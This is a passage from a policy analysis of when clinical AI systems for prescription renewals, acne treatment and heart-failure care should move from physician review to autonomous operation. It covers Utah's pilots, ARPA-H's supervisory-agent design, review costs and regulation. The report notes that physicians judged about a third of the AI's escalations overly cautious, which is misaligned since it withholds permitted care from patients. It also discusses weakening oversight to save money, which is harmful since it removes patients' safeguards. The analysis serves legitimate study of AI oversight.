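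These thresholds set the standard in advance, which Doctronic's agreement did not do, but they count all disagreements equally. In the first stage, four unnecessary escalations would use up Legion's allowance, while a single missed case of suicidal thinking would fall within it.

A 98% agreement threshold may also be higher than the rate at which doctors agree with each other. Doctronic's reviewers disagreed with its AI about as often as they disagreed with each other, and they questioned 9% of the renewals it recommended. Legion's decisions may be easier because its list of drugs is narrower. But if its reviewers report 99% agreement, the state should check whether that reflects excellent performance by the AI or rushed reviews.

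### The pilots approved in October 2026

In October the state approved three more pilots. Nolla Health's covers first prescriptions for acne, August AI's covers prescription refills, and Expect Fitness's covers care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three systems could eventually work without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health* (Vaidya, 2026).

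Nolla's pilot is the largest step because its AI diagnoses the patient and chooses the drug, which a clinician has already done in a renewal. Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, describes it as the state's first pilot in which an AI writes initial prescriptions. The AI may treat only mild or moderate acne in adults, using only creams and other treatments applied to the skin. It may not prescribe oral drugs such as isotretinoin, which can cause severe birth defects, and it must exclude patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding.

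The FAQ describes Nolla's three stages. In the first, two independent physicians must approve every prescription before it reaches a pharmacy. In the second, review is weekly and happens after the AI has acted. Nolla may apply to move to this stage after hundreds of cases if it has sustained at least 95% concordance and the AI has not missed any *hard stops*, which are conditions that require it to block or escalate the request. In the third, physicians review at least 10% of cases each month, along with every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement.

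| Pilot | Cases under review before action | Condition for leaving that stage | Next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, as signed | 250 patients | No numerical pass mark | Review of every decision for 1,000 patients |
| Doctronic, as amended | 250 filled prescriptions per medication group | Approval by the policy office; no published pass mark | No announced change |
| Legion Health | 250 requests | More than 98% agreement | Review of 1,000 requests, with more than 99% agreement |
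| Nolla Health | Hundreds of cases, each with two physicians | At least 95% concordance and no missed hard stops | Weekly review after action |

Whether Doctronic's five-month results would pass depends on the rule and on which agreement rate is used. The first physician's 91% agreement on recommended renewals would fall short of both Nolla's and Legion's concordance marks. The 97% figure would meet Nolla's mark but not Legion's. Under the amended Doctronic rule, the company could qualify with either figure once physicians had approved enough prescriptions and the office had agreed. A pass mark should therefore specify whose agreement counts and whether the rate includes escalations.

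Nolla's rule is the best of these because it separates dangerous omissions from ordinary disagreements. It allows no dangerous omissions but permits more disagreements, which is sensible when two good dermatologists might choose different creams. If the two physicians review the cases separately, the state can also estimate how many errors each of them misses.

The weakness is that hard stops may come up too rarely to test the AI well. If Nolla handles 300 requests and 2% of them involve an excluded patient, the AI has only six chances to fail. Even if it catches all six, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 39%. The agreement would be stronger if it required a minimum number of hard-stop cases, including realistic test records if too few occur naturally. Some hard stops also depend on patients' answers, and a patient who doesn't yet know that she is pregnant can't report it.

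August AI's refill pilot works much like the other two, with a physician reviewing each refill until the company meets the benchmarks in its agreement. The FAQ limits Expect Fitness's system to assessments, symptom screening, conservative exercises and related care tools. Concordance is a particularly poor guide here because two physiotherapists may reasonably recommend different exercises. It would be more important to measure how often the AI gives exercises to a patient who needs a medical examination first.

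### Outside evaluators and advisers

The state has also changed how it reviews proposals. Independent clinicians and an advisory network now assess each one, and the medical board's AI working group gives feedback before the company revises its plan. Stevens (2026), in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, reported the addition of outside evaluators in October. According to the FAQ, these evaluators will vet the clinical and technical side of new proposals. For the acne and pelvic floor pilots, independent auditing firms and academic health organisations will also stress-test the safeguards and examine decision records with patients' identities removed.

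To its credit, the state invited Mello, one of the pilot's most prominent critics, to join the advisory group, which also includes pharmacists, physicians, a state legislator and a partner in a venture capital firm. But advisers don't decide whether the system moves to greater autonomy, and there may come to be more work than the available people can handle. In its slides, the state asked the medical board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals.

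The independent audits will be most useful if auditors can link each decision to what happened to the patient afterward. With a log that omits names, auditors can check that the AI asked about blood tests and followed its rules. But they can't discover that it renewed lisinopril for a patient with high potassium unless someone links the log entry to the patient's laboratory record. This can be done without revealing the patient's name to the auditor, but the state has to arrange it before the data arrive.

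## Deadlines, commercial pressure and the cost of delay

Utah can refuse to advance Doctronic's system, but the state, the company and its investors all work to deadlines. A deadline can stop people from putting off a decision forever. It becomes dangerous when the people in charge would lose more by missing it than by advancing a system that isn't ready.

### Where the dates come from

The law sets some deadlines, since regulatory sandboxes have to end. Doctronic had to request any extension of its 12-month agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy at least 30 days before it expired. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), doctors were still reviewing every order in early July. That left less than four months of the original term for the two remaining phases. The company expected to move to fully automated refills soon.

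Investors also have expectations. In March 2026 Doctronic raised $40 million, its third funding round in under a year. According to the announcement, the company's product was the first AI to renew prescriptions legally in the United States and began doing so autonomously in December 2025. But in the terms used here, the system was under review before action that month and for at least seven months afterwards. Co-founder Matt Pavelle told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) he hoped that within two years AI would handle more of the routine work that doesn't need a physician's judgment. He suggested drugs for strep throat and recurrent urinary infections as candidates.

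States also compete. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) presents Utah as the first state to evaluate autonomous renewals. Doctronic's other founder, Adam Oskowitz, told Fierce Healthcare that the company chose Utah partly because it had the "most mature AI sandbox". The company has since talked to regulators in Arizona. Texas and Wyoming have similar programmes, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

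The published record supports a weaker claim than the Utah Medical Licensing Board made in its April letter, which inferred motives from these facts.

| Documented | Reasonable inference | Not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Doctronic raised $40 million while physicians still reviewed every renewal | Its investors expect it to need much less physician time per patient | That investors set a date for promotion |
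| Utah publicises being first | Officials would like the pilot to succeed | That Utah weakened a safeguard to stay ahead |
| Companies can choose which state to approach | A state with strict conditions may lose applicants | That any company left Utah because of its conditions |

Some evidence suggests that people can resist the pressure to promote a system to autonomous operation. Doctronic spent longer in phase one than its publicity implied, and Utah tightened the rules after the launch. But the pressure can still exist, so a good promotion rule should work even if the people applying it have strong reasons to want a particular answer.

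### ADVOCATE's timetable

The most detailed public timetable for clinical autonomy comes from the American government. The Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), which funds ambitious medical research, opened a programme called ADVOCATE in January 2026. The American Hospital Association (2026) says the programme is part of the effort to advance the White House's AI action plan. ADVOCATE pays teams to build an AI agent for people with heart failure or a recent heart attack. The agent would talk to patients between appointments, write prescriptions and change doses. A second AI, the *supervisory agent*, would check the first one's actions and decide which could go ahead without a clinician.

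ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026) lays out 39 months of work.

| Month | Milestone | Conditions for the patient-facing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Prototypes ready for early testing with patients and clinicians | No numerical mark |
| 9 to 12 | Independent evaluation on synthetic patients, then a first selection of teams | Serious error rate below 5%; more than 85% of triage decisions and other actions appropriate; non-inferior to cardiologists |
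| 21 to 24 | Second evaluation, with people using the agents, then a second selection | Serious error rate below 3%; more than 95% of triage decisions and other actions appropriate; non-inferior to cardiologists |
| 24 to 39 | Randomised studies against usual care in health systems | Researchers track hospital admissions, cardiovascular deaths and serious adverse events |

The start of ARPA-H's programme has already slipped. ARPA-H planned to choose its teams in June 2026, but UpDoc (2026), one of the winners, announced its selection on 9 September. Three teams are building patient-facing agents, and Stanford University is building the supervisory agent. ARPA-H has committed up to $33.7 million for the first year of the $62.7 million programme, and requires the patient-facing teams to send the FDA an application within 24 months of their contracts.

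Haider Warraich, the cardiologist who manages ADVOCATE, openly uses the timetable to press regulators to move faster. In Fierce Healthcare's *The Trump administration is creating clinical AI agents*, he calls new technology a "forcing function" for policy, though he also wanted the programme to gather the data that regulators need. The solicitation states that the supervisory agent should "get past the current paradigm" in which clinicians approve an AI's output before it affects treatment. ADVOCATE can therefore meet its own goal only if agents are promoted to autonomous operation, which could make it hard for its managers to conclude that the agents aren't ready.

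Even so, the design is much better than a schedule. ARPA-H published numerical targets before anyone had built the agents, and it expects to drop some teams. It hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory as an outside evaluator. Teams must apply to the FDA by the 24-month deadline, but the FDA can still reject their applications.

ARPA-H's criteria need more work because they don't define a serious error, give a margin for non-inferiority, or state whether the 3% applies to patients, conversations or single actions. The last point matters a great deal in heart failure, where clinicians raise the doses of four classes of drug step by step over several months. If a patient needs ten adjustments and each has an independent 3% chance of a serious error, she has a 26% chance of at least one. *Atman Health Receives ARPA-H Award to Build Agentic AI for Cardiovascular Care* (Hodson,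 2026) quotes Rahul Deo of Atman Health, another of the chosen teams, warning that one wrong adjustment can send a patient to the emergency department with high potassium, kidney injury or an abnormal heart rhythm.

The supervisory agent should stop many of these errors. Suppose the patient-facing agent takes 1,000 actions, 30 of them seriously wrong, and the supervisor classifies 95% of both good and bad actions correctly. It would stop 28 or 29 of the errors and miss one or two. It would also flag about 48 sound actions, so clinicians would see 77 cases instead of 1,000. But these figures assume that the supervisor's mistakes are unrelated to the first agent's. ARPA-H requires the teams to develop the two agents independently for this reason, though both could still misread the same incomplete record.

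The timetable also leaves little slack. Each independent evaluation has to finish within two months, and ARPA-H warns that a late study for any one team could delay the entire programme. Two months is probably enough to test for a 3% serious-error rate. About 300 cases with no more than four serious errors would rule out a higher rate, and an agent with a true rate of 1% would have roughly an 80% chance of passing. A harder problem is that, if all three teams miss the target, ARPA-H could still advance the best of three unsafe agents to keep the health-system studies on time, because continuation is at the government's sole discretion and depends on funding as well as results. ARPA-H could prevent this by committing to advance no team that misses the serious-error target.

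Atman plans to apply at month 12 for permission to study the device in patients, and to run a shadow-mode study at one centre before seeking marketing authorisation by month 24. If the shadow-mode study runs late, Atman will have to choose between applying with less evidence and missing the date.

### What a clinician's check costs

In January, Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reported that Doctronic charged $4 per renewal, which the company said covered checking the patient's identity and retrieving records. By July, according to Doctronic's *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), renewals were free. A video visit with one of its physicians costs $39 or the patient's insurance copayment.

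Doctronic hasn't published what a review costs. If a physician costs $150 an hour and takes four minutes to review a renewal, each review would cost $10.

| Share of renewals reviewed | Review cost per renewal | Left from a $4 fee | Renewals per physician-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $10.00 | −$6.00 | 15 |
| 10% | $1.00 | $3.00 | 150 |
| 5% | $0.50 | $3.50 | 300 |

When a physician reviews every renewal, the company loses money on each one, even before any other expenses. Health Tech World's *Doctronic raises US$40m Series B* (2026) reports that Pavelle says insurers see Doctronic as "unlimited primary care at a predictable cost". Nobody could offer that if a physician had to read each case.

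Almost all the savings come from the move to the final phase, when physicians review only a sample of decisions. In Utah's second phase, physicians still check every decision, only later, so the company's review costs hardly change. Those costs fall by 90% when sampling begins, which is also when patients lose the most protection. Reducing the sample from 10% to 5% then saves only another 50 cents per renewal. A state could therefore require review of 20% of renewals for the first year, at an average cost of $2 across all renewals, without ruining the business.

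After that promotion, the financial pressure shifts from reviews to escalations. In Utah's early results, the AI escalated 28% of requests, and physicians considered about a third of those escalations overly cautious. If an escalation takes ten minutes of a physician's time, it costs $25. For every 1,000 requests, escalations would cost $7,000, while reviewing 5% of the other 720 would cost $360. Eliminating the 87 overcautious escalations would save $2,175, about six times as much as halving the review sample from 10% to 5%. A company could easily save that money by adjusting the AI to escalate less, so a promotion rule should treat a change in the escalation threshold as a safety matter, even if the company presents it as a convenience.

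The incentive depends on who pays. Medical Economics reported that patients whose requests the AI didn't clear could have a free video visit. If Doctronic charged them $39 instead, it would gain from escalating too many requests. Nolla Health, which runs Utah's acne pilot, charges from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce. With two physicians approving each prescription at the hypothetical $10 per physician, a patient's first review would cost about four months of subscription fees at the lowest price.

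Commercial interests can also favour caution. Doctronic has malpractice insurance that covers its AI, and a death caused by a careless renewal could cost the company far more than it saved on reviewers. But such a loss is rare and uncertain, and the company has to pay its reviewers every month.

### The case for moving quickly

Delaying autonomous operation can also harm patients, but nobody files an incident report when a patient runs out of blood-pressure tablets while waiting for an appointment and has a stroke. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that missed medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States, and that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription. Taken at face value, these figures imply about 37,500 deaths a year. Faster renewals could prevent only some of them, since Pavelle's examples of friction include patients who can't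 afford the drug.

Doctor shortages make the delay worse. According to Doctronic's proposal to Utah, all but five of the state's counties have too few primary care physicians in at least part of the county. Medical Economics cites a projected national shortage of up to 86,000 physicians by 2036, and an average wait of about 26 days for a new patient's appointment in major cities. That wait is a fair measure of the delay for someone whose doctor has retired, though not for an existing patient who needs a renewal. State officials told Fortune (2026) that the programme would help most in rural areas, where clinicians are already overstretched.

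The argument is even stronger for heart failure. Doctors know which drugs work, yet Hodson reports that in major patient registries only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four classes. Of 3,143 American counties, 1,454 have no practising cardiologist. An AI could save lives among patients who would otherwise see no cardiologist and stay on a low dose for years, even if it made more mistakes than a good cardiologist.

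John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association, told Fortune that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. That is true, but patients also face risks when no physician is available to make the decision. Anyone who opposes moving a system to autonomous operation should have to estimate what happens to patients during the delay.

However, patients can still use a supervised AI while its promotion is delayed, which advocates of speed often overlook. Utah's patients could already use Doctronic during phase one, with a physician approving each renewal. The only harm from another six months of that arrangement would be the extra wait for approval and any access lost to a shortage of reviewers. If a physician approves a renewal within an hour, almost no one goes without tablets because of the wait. The case for speed is much stronger when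 reviewers can't keep up and patients wait for days.

### A break-even error rate

We can compare the two kinds of harm with a simple calculation. Let *g* be the share of requests in which promotion prevents a gap in treatment, and let *h* be the chance that such a gap causes serious harm. Promotion then does more good than harm as long as the additional serious harm from AI errors, per request, is below

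*e\* = g × h*

Suppose a health system receives 100,000 renewal requests a year. Without promotion, 5% of patients would run out of tablets, and one gap in 500 would lead to serious harm such as a hospital admission. Promotion would prevent 5,000 gaps and ten serious harms. It would therefore break even if it caused ten additional serious harms per 100,000 requests, or 1 in 10,000. All these numbers are invented, and the break-even rate depends heavily on the 5% figure.

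| Situation without promotion | Share left without tablets (*g*) | Harm per gap (*h*) | Break-even rate (*e\**) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physician approves the AI's renewals within hours | 0.2% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 250,000 |
| Patients wait for a busy clinic | 5% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Half the patients have no other way to renew | 50% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 1,000 |

The same AI could thus be safe enough to promote in a county without doctors but not in a city where reviewers answer the same morning. However, the county's patients also have fewer people to notice the AI's mistakes, so *e* may be higher there too. A hospital should measure *e* locally if it can.

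These are rates of harm, and most errors cause no harm. If one missed escalation in 20 leads to serious harm, a break-even harm rate of 1 in 10,000 allows two additional missed escalations per 1,000 requests. The rate of missed escalations is much more practical to measure than the rate of harm.

Utah's first stage is far too small to settle the matter, because the upper limit after 250 clean cases is 119 times the busy clinic's break-even rate. This health system would collect the 30,000 clean cases needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 10,000 in less than four months. Under the same assumptions, promotion would have prevented three serious harms during those months.

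Whether the test is worth three harms depends on how likely the AI is to be unsafe. Suppose an unsafe version would cause one additional serious harm in every 500 requests, or 60 over the test period, and a safe version would cause none. Over those few months, testing first would lead to less harm on average than immediate promotion only if the chance that the AI is unsafe is above 5%. But an unsafe system that nobody tested could continue for years, causing about 190 more serious harms a year than it prevented. The test is worthwhile even at probabilities well below 5%, unless monitoring after promotion would expose the problem just as quickly.

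The calculation also treats all serious harms as equal and adds them up across people. A patient hurt by a wrong prescription may have a stronger complaint than one who suffered because a service wasn't available. A panel that agrees could require the AI to prevent two harms for each one it causes, which would halve the break-even rate.

### Time served and competence in medical training

Medicine has had a similar argument about its own trainees. Most doctors qualify in a specialty after a set number of years, if their supervisors are satisfied. Supporters of competence-based training want trainees to advance when they show they can do the work, so the length of training would depend on how quickly each trainee learns.

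The best evidence concerns single procedures. *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (Seymour et al., 2002) compared 16 surgical trainees, randomly assigned to ordinary training or to additional practice on a simulator until they matched a standard set by experienced surgeons. The simulator group then made about 1.2 errors per gallbladder operation on real patients, compared with 7.4 in the other group. Additional practice could explain much of that difference. Mazzone and colleagues (2021) address this in a meta-analysis of 12 randomised trials of "proficiency-based progression", in which trainees must reach a set standard before moving on. It found about 60% fewer errors than with conventional training.

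Barsuk and colleagues (2009) measured harm to patients. Trainee doctors at a Chicago hospital practised inserting central venous catheters, tubes placed in large veins, on a simulator until they reached a minimum score. Bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit where they then worked fell from 3.2 to 0.5 per 1,000 catheter-days. This was a before-and-after comparison, so other improvements may have contributed, but a second unit in the same hospital had no similar fall.

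Evidence about entire training programmes is weaker. The University of Toronto began a competence-based programme in orthopaedic surgery in 2009. Nousiainen and colleagues (2018) reported on its first eight years and found that some trainees finished sooner, although shortening training wasn't the programme's aim. Their report covers one programme and doesn't establish whether its graduates' patients did better.

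These results support using pass marks for well-defined tasks, including many that a clinical AI might perform. They provide less support for dropping the minimum number of cases. Years on the wards expose a trainee to rare emergencies that no short assessment includes, and a minimum caseload serves the same purpose for an AI. Supervisors can also reasonably expect a surgeon who handles 50 varied cases well to cope with the next slightly unusual one, but an AI may handle 5,000 well and then fail on a scanned letter that any trainee could read.

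### Cruise

People often cite Cruise, the driverless-taxi company owned by General Motors, as a warning about expanding too fast. In 2021 General Motors told investors that Cruise could earn $50 billion a year by 2030. On 10 August 2023 California's Public Utilities Commission allowed Cruise and its rival Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles asked the company to halve its fleet there.

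On 2 October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. It considered the cars unsafe for public use and accused the company of misrepresenting safety information.

Cruise commissioned two investigations, which reported in January 2024. Exponent, an engineering firm, found that the car had misclassified the collision as a side impact, which led it to pull over when it should have stayed still. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how Cruise had dealt with regulators and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. It didn't find that employees had set out to deceive regulators, though Cruise later admitted, in a settlement with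 federal prosecutors, to filing a false report about the crash.

The allegation that a growth target caused the crash comes mainly from the press, and neither investigation reached that conclusion. In November 2023 *The New York Times* reported that company insiders blamed a culture that put speed ahead of safety, and described a chief executive determined to beat Waymo. Their account is plausible, and Quinn Emanuel's report is weak evidence against it, because the firm focused on what Cruise did after the crash and not on the decision to expand. But commercial pressure alone can't explain why Cruise lost its permits, because Waymo received the same permission on the same day, faced the same competition and kept its permits.

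The crash does support the narrower lesson that it's safer to expand in steps, with time between them for rare failures to show up. Few safety tests would include a pedestrian thrown in front of the car by somebody else, but such events will happen more often with more cars on the road for more hours. A clinical AI that goes from 1,250 patients to 100,000 will also face situations that its trial never contained.

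### Deadlines for a decision

A *promotion deadline* commits people to expanding the system's autonomy by a certain date. A *decision deadline* commits them only to reviewing the evidence by that date and deciding whether to expand its autonomy, continue the present supervision, narrow the operating scope or end the trial.

Hospitals and states should set decision deadlines more often. Without one, a hospital can leave a safe system under full review for years because no one wants to approve the change, or because the reviewers would lose work. Deadlines also address the complaint that safety criteria allow endless delay. A state could promise to decide within 60 days of receiving complete results, so that a company whose system passes doesn't have to wait until an official has time.

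The default outcome when nobody makes a decision is just as important. Utah's agreement handles this well, because the waiver lapses at the end of its term unless the state grants an extension. If a contract instead promoted the system automatically unless an official objected within 30 days, the AI could gain autonomy just because the regulator was too busy or understaffed to respond in time.

Suppose the hospital in the sample rule sets a decision deadline of 30 June for its trial of 5,000 requests, and has only 3,800 by then. The panel could let the trial continue to 5,000 if there is no safety reason to stop, or end it because recruitment is too slow. Even if the results look good so far, the panel shouldn't promote the system on 3,800 requests, because it chose 5,000 to rule out a particular level of harm.

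As written, ADVOCATE's selections at months 12 and 24 are deadlines for deciding whether any agent advances. They would become deadlines for advancing one if ARPA-H felt obliged to send at least one agent into the health-system studies regardless of the evaluation results.

### Signs that a date is driving the decision

Outsiders can rarely see why a hospital or regulator approved a promotion, but they can compare the original plan with what happened. These signs should prompt questions:

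- Somebody changes a pass mark, the definition of an error or the excluded patients after seeing the results.
- The company announces a launch date before the supervised stage has finished.
- Officials report how many cases the system has completed, but not how many it got wrong.
- The hospital has already reassigned the reviewers, or left their pay out of next year's budget.
- Reviewers check cases much faster as the date approaches, or stop recording minor disagreements.
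- The evaluators shorten patient follow-up, so slow harms such as rising potassium no longer count.
- Staff close unresolved incidents in a batch shortly before the decision.
- The system fails and takes the test again until it passes.
- Nobody can name a result that would have stopped the promotion.

None of these proves bad faith. A hospital might discover that its doctors agree with one another only 91% of the time, so its 98% concordance threshold was never realistic. It would be right to change the threshold, but it should publish the old one, the new one and the reason, then test the system against the new threshold on cases that nobody has yet seen.

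## Who authorises the step and who answers for harm

A pass mark protects patients only if someone has the power to enforce it. In the United States, different bodies have that power over four separate decisions.

| Decision | Who makes it | Evidence they can ask for | How they can stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device clearance | The FDA | Studies of safety and effectiveness for a stated use | Refuse or withdraw authorisation, or order a recall |
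| Permission to practise or prescribe | State legislatures and licensing agencies | Training and exams for people; for AI, whatever the state chooses | Suspend a licence or end a waiver |
| Deployment | A hospital, clinic or telehealth company | Local tests, shadow mode, a staffing plan | Switch the system off |
| Payment | Government programmes and private insurers | Proof that patients benefit at a reasonable cost | Refuse to pay |

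Approval at one stage doesn't guarantee approval at the others. The FDA authorised IDx-DR, but each clinic decides whether to install it and each insurer decides whether to pay for it. A hospital can run a system below the autonomy level that its clearance allows, as Vestre Viken planned to do with ChestLink. Raising it to that level later is mostly the hospital's decision. The hospital knows its patients and staff better than any regulator, but it may have no one who can judge a non-inferiority margin, and it may already have budgeted for the savings.

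Doctronic bypasses most of these decisions. It employs its own physicians and deals directly with patients, so it doesn't need a hospital to deploy it. It charges patients little or nothing for a renewal, so it doesn't need an insurer to pay. The remaining decisions belong to the FDA and the state of Utah.

### When software counts as a medical device

American law exempts some clinical software from device regulation. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

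- It doesn't analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
- It works with ordinary medical information, such as a laboratory result in the patient's record.
- It supports a health professional's decision and doesn't replace her judgment.
- It lets her review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely mainly on the software.

Image-reading systems such as IDx-DR fail the first condition. So do automated insulin systems, because the FDA treats continuous glucose readings as a signal.

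Promotion to autonomous operation can turn exempt prescription software into a regulated device without any change to the code. The guidance's examples of exempt software include a program that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin. A program that flagged high potassium when a doctor renewed lisinopril would probably be exempt too. But if the same program sent the renewal to the pharmacy by itself, it would fail the last two conditions because no professional would be reviewing a recommendation.

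The exemption depends on what the developer intends clinicians to be able to do with the software. The FDA acknowledges automation bias, and it excludes software for urgent decisions from the exemption because clinicians wouldn't have time to check the reasoning. But software might still be exempt in a clinic whose doctors approve routine renewals in three seconds each, as long as the explanation was there for them to read.

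The FDA revised this guidance twice in January 2026. Under the 2022 version, software that gave one recommendation rather than a list of options generally counted as a device. The agency now says it won't enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. For example, a program may suggest a single antibiotic for a doctor to consider. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* calls this use of enforcement discretion "material", while Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that the revision isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift.

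Both descriptions are fair. The change makes it easier to introduce a system without going to the FDA if someone reviews its output before acting on it, but it gives no new freedom to a system that acts alone. The FDA also made the change without public consultation, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, consider unusual for changes of this size. Guidance doesn't bind the FDA, so a later administration could reverse the change as easily as it was made.

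### Change control plans

Developers of AI devices can ask the FDA to approve some future changes in advance. In a *predetermined change control plan*, the developer describes each planned change, how it will test the new version and what results that version must achieve. If the FDA accepts the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. Plans are available under all three main routes to market, but some changes still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

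A predetermined change control plan resembles a promotion rule because it sets the test and the required result in advance, but it probably can't cover the most important promotions. The FDA expects planned changes to stay within the device's intended use, and reporting an X-ray without a radiologist is normally a different use from helping a radiologist report it. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) gives the purpose of these plans as "iterative improvement", which fits retraining a model much better than giving it more authority.

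A developer that wants to move its device from supervised to autonomous use therefore has two realistic options. It can collect evidence at the supervised level and then apply again for autonomous use, or it can seek clearance for autonomous use at the start and let hospitals begin with more supervision than the clearance requires. The second option is quicker, but the FDA has to judge autonomous use before anyone has seen the system working in ordinary clinics, and each hospital has to write its own rule for when to reduce supervision.

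### The FDA and Utah

The FDA has taken no clear public position on whether Doctronic's system is a device. Dinsmore reports that the agency declined to comment on the pilot and called the issue outside its purview. In a July 2026 report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, an FDA spokesperson said the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots and was committed to encouraging innovation while keeping safety central. Doctronic's executives would not tell the newspaper whether they had asked the FDA for permission.

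Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel quoted by IT Brief UK, thinks this could be right, because a system that renews prescriptions functions as a practitioner. But he adds that the FDA has said it can treat AI as a device when it diagnoses, treats or prevents disease. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Doctronic's system meets the definition of a device in the FDA's guidance. Researchers cited in Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* also examine whether the system needs federal review before use.

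The case for calling Doctronic's software a device seems stronger. Under the FDA's guidance, software that gives recommendations to patients meets the definition, and Doctronic's also acts on its own conclusion. Software can do a practitioner's work and still be a device, since the FDA regulates IDx-DR, which makes a diagnosis that an eye specialist would otherwise make. The federal government is also inconsistent on this question, because ARPA-H requires the teams building its heart-failure agents to apply to the FDA.

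If the FDA is simply choosing not to act, patients shouldn't take that as approval, and the agency could still intervene. Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy makes the company responsible for obtaining any federal permission it needs.

A bill before the U.S. Congress, the *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (H.R. 238), would let an AI count as a practitioner eligible to prescribe drugs if both the state authorised it and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it. That would settle who has to agree, but not how much evidence either should require. The bill has made little progress since its introduction in January 2025. Modern Action, a website that tracks legislation, lists its referral to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce as the latest step. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

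### What Utah's sandbox can waive

Utah's AI office can relax a state law or rule for one company and one product, but only if the agency that regulates the industry also signs the agreement. For Doctronic, that agency was the state's licensing division. The agreement can't waive federal law, and any state law it doesn't mention still applies.

Doctronic's agreement makes three main exceptions. The licensing division won't treat the AI's renewals as unlicensed practice. It excuses the AI from some duties of a telehealth provider, including the duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it. It also promises not to discipline the physicians named on the prescriptions, subject to conditions relevant to liability.

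The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Policy Act* (2024) requires little evidence at the start. An applicant must show technical competence, enough money, a plan to monitor risks, a suitably limited test, and potential benefits to consumers that "may outweigh" the identified risks. A company could meet that standard without having run a trial. Any stricter requirement, including a pass mark, has to be negotiated in the individual agreement.

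The state's power to stop a pilot is much stronger. The office can end an agreement without cause and immediately remove a company that breaks its terms, and it must audit each participant regularly. The Utah Legislature amended the Act in 2026 to allow two 12-month extensions, although Doctronic's agreement mentions only one. A pilot can therefore last at most three years, after which only the legislature or the licensing agency can make the change permanent.

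Utah's medical licensing board has no power to order a suspension. When it sent a letter demanding one in April, the Utah Department of Commerce replied that the board serves "in an advisory capacity". The department also objected to the letter because the board may make such recommendations only in public meetings.

### Europe and the United Kingdom

In the European Union, the Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm that a wrong decision could cause. Software that informs diagnosis or treatment is at least Class IIa. It is Class IIb if a wrong decision could seriously damage a patient's health, and Class III if it could cause death. In all three classes, the manufacturer needs a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation designated by a national authority to check the evidence. Under the software rule, the class doesn't depend on whether a clinician reviews the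 decision, but a separate rule accounts for autonomy by putting closed-loop treatment systems in Class III. Each member state still controls permission to prescribe.

The EU's AI Act adds a duty of human oversight for high-risk AI, which includes most AI that needs a notified body's certificate. The oversight must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, guard against automation bias, and override or stop it. The Act doesn't require a clinician to approve every decision, so reviewing decisions after the system has acted could satisfy the duty, and perhaps reviewing only a sample could too. The Act's approach to change control resembles the FDA's, because a change that the provider specified in the original assessment doesn't require a new assessment.

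The oversight duty doesn't yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a start date of 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to August 2028 at the latest.

Britain's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), has run a sandbox called the AI Airlock since 2024. Developers, the regulator and the health service use it to work out how to test products that the existing rules fit badly. Unlike Utah's sandbox, it doesn't let an AI prescribe, and taking part doesn't authorise a product for sale. In September 2025 the MHRA set up a national commission to recommend new rules for AI in healthcare. The commission asked for evidence on questions including how to divide responsibility between companies, healthcare providers and regulators.

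None of these regimes has a general rule for how much evidence a system needs before it moves to a higher level of autonomy. The FDA and Europe's notified bodies assess whatever use the developer claims, so they would want evidence about autonomous use, but they don't say how many supervised cases or what error rate would justify the move. Utah's agreements with Legion Health and Nolla Health come closest to such a rule, but each binds only one company.

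### Liability when no clinician has seen the case

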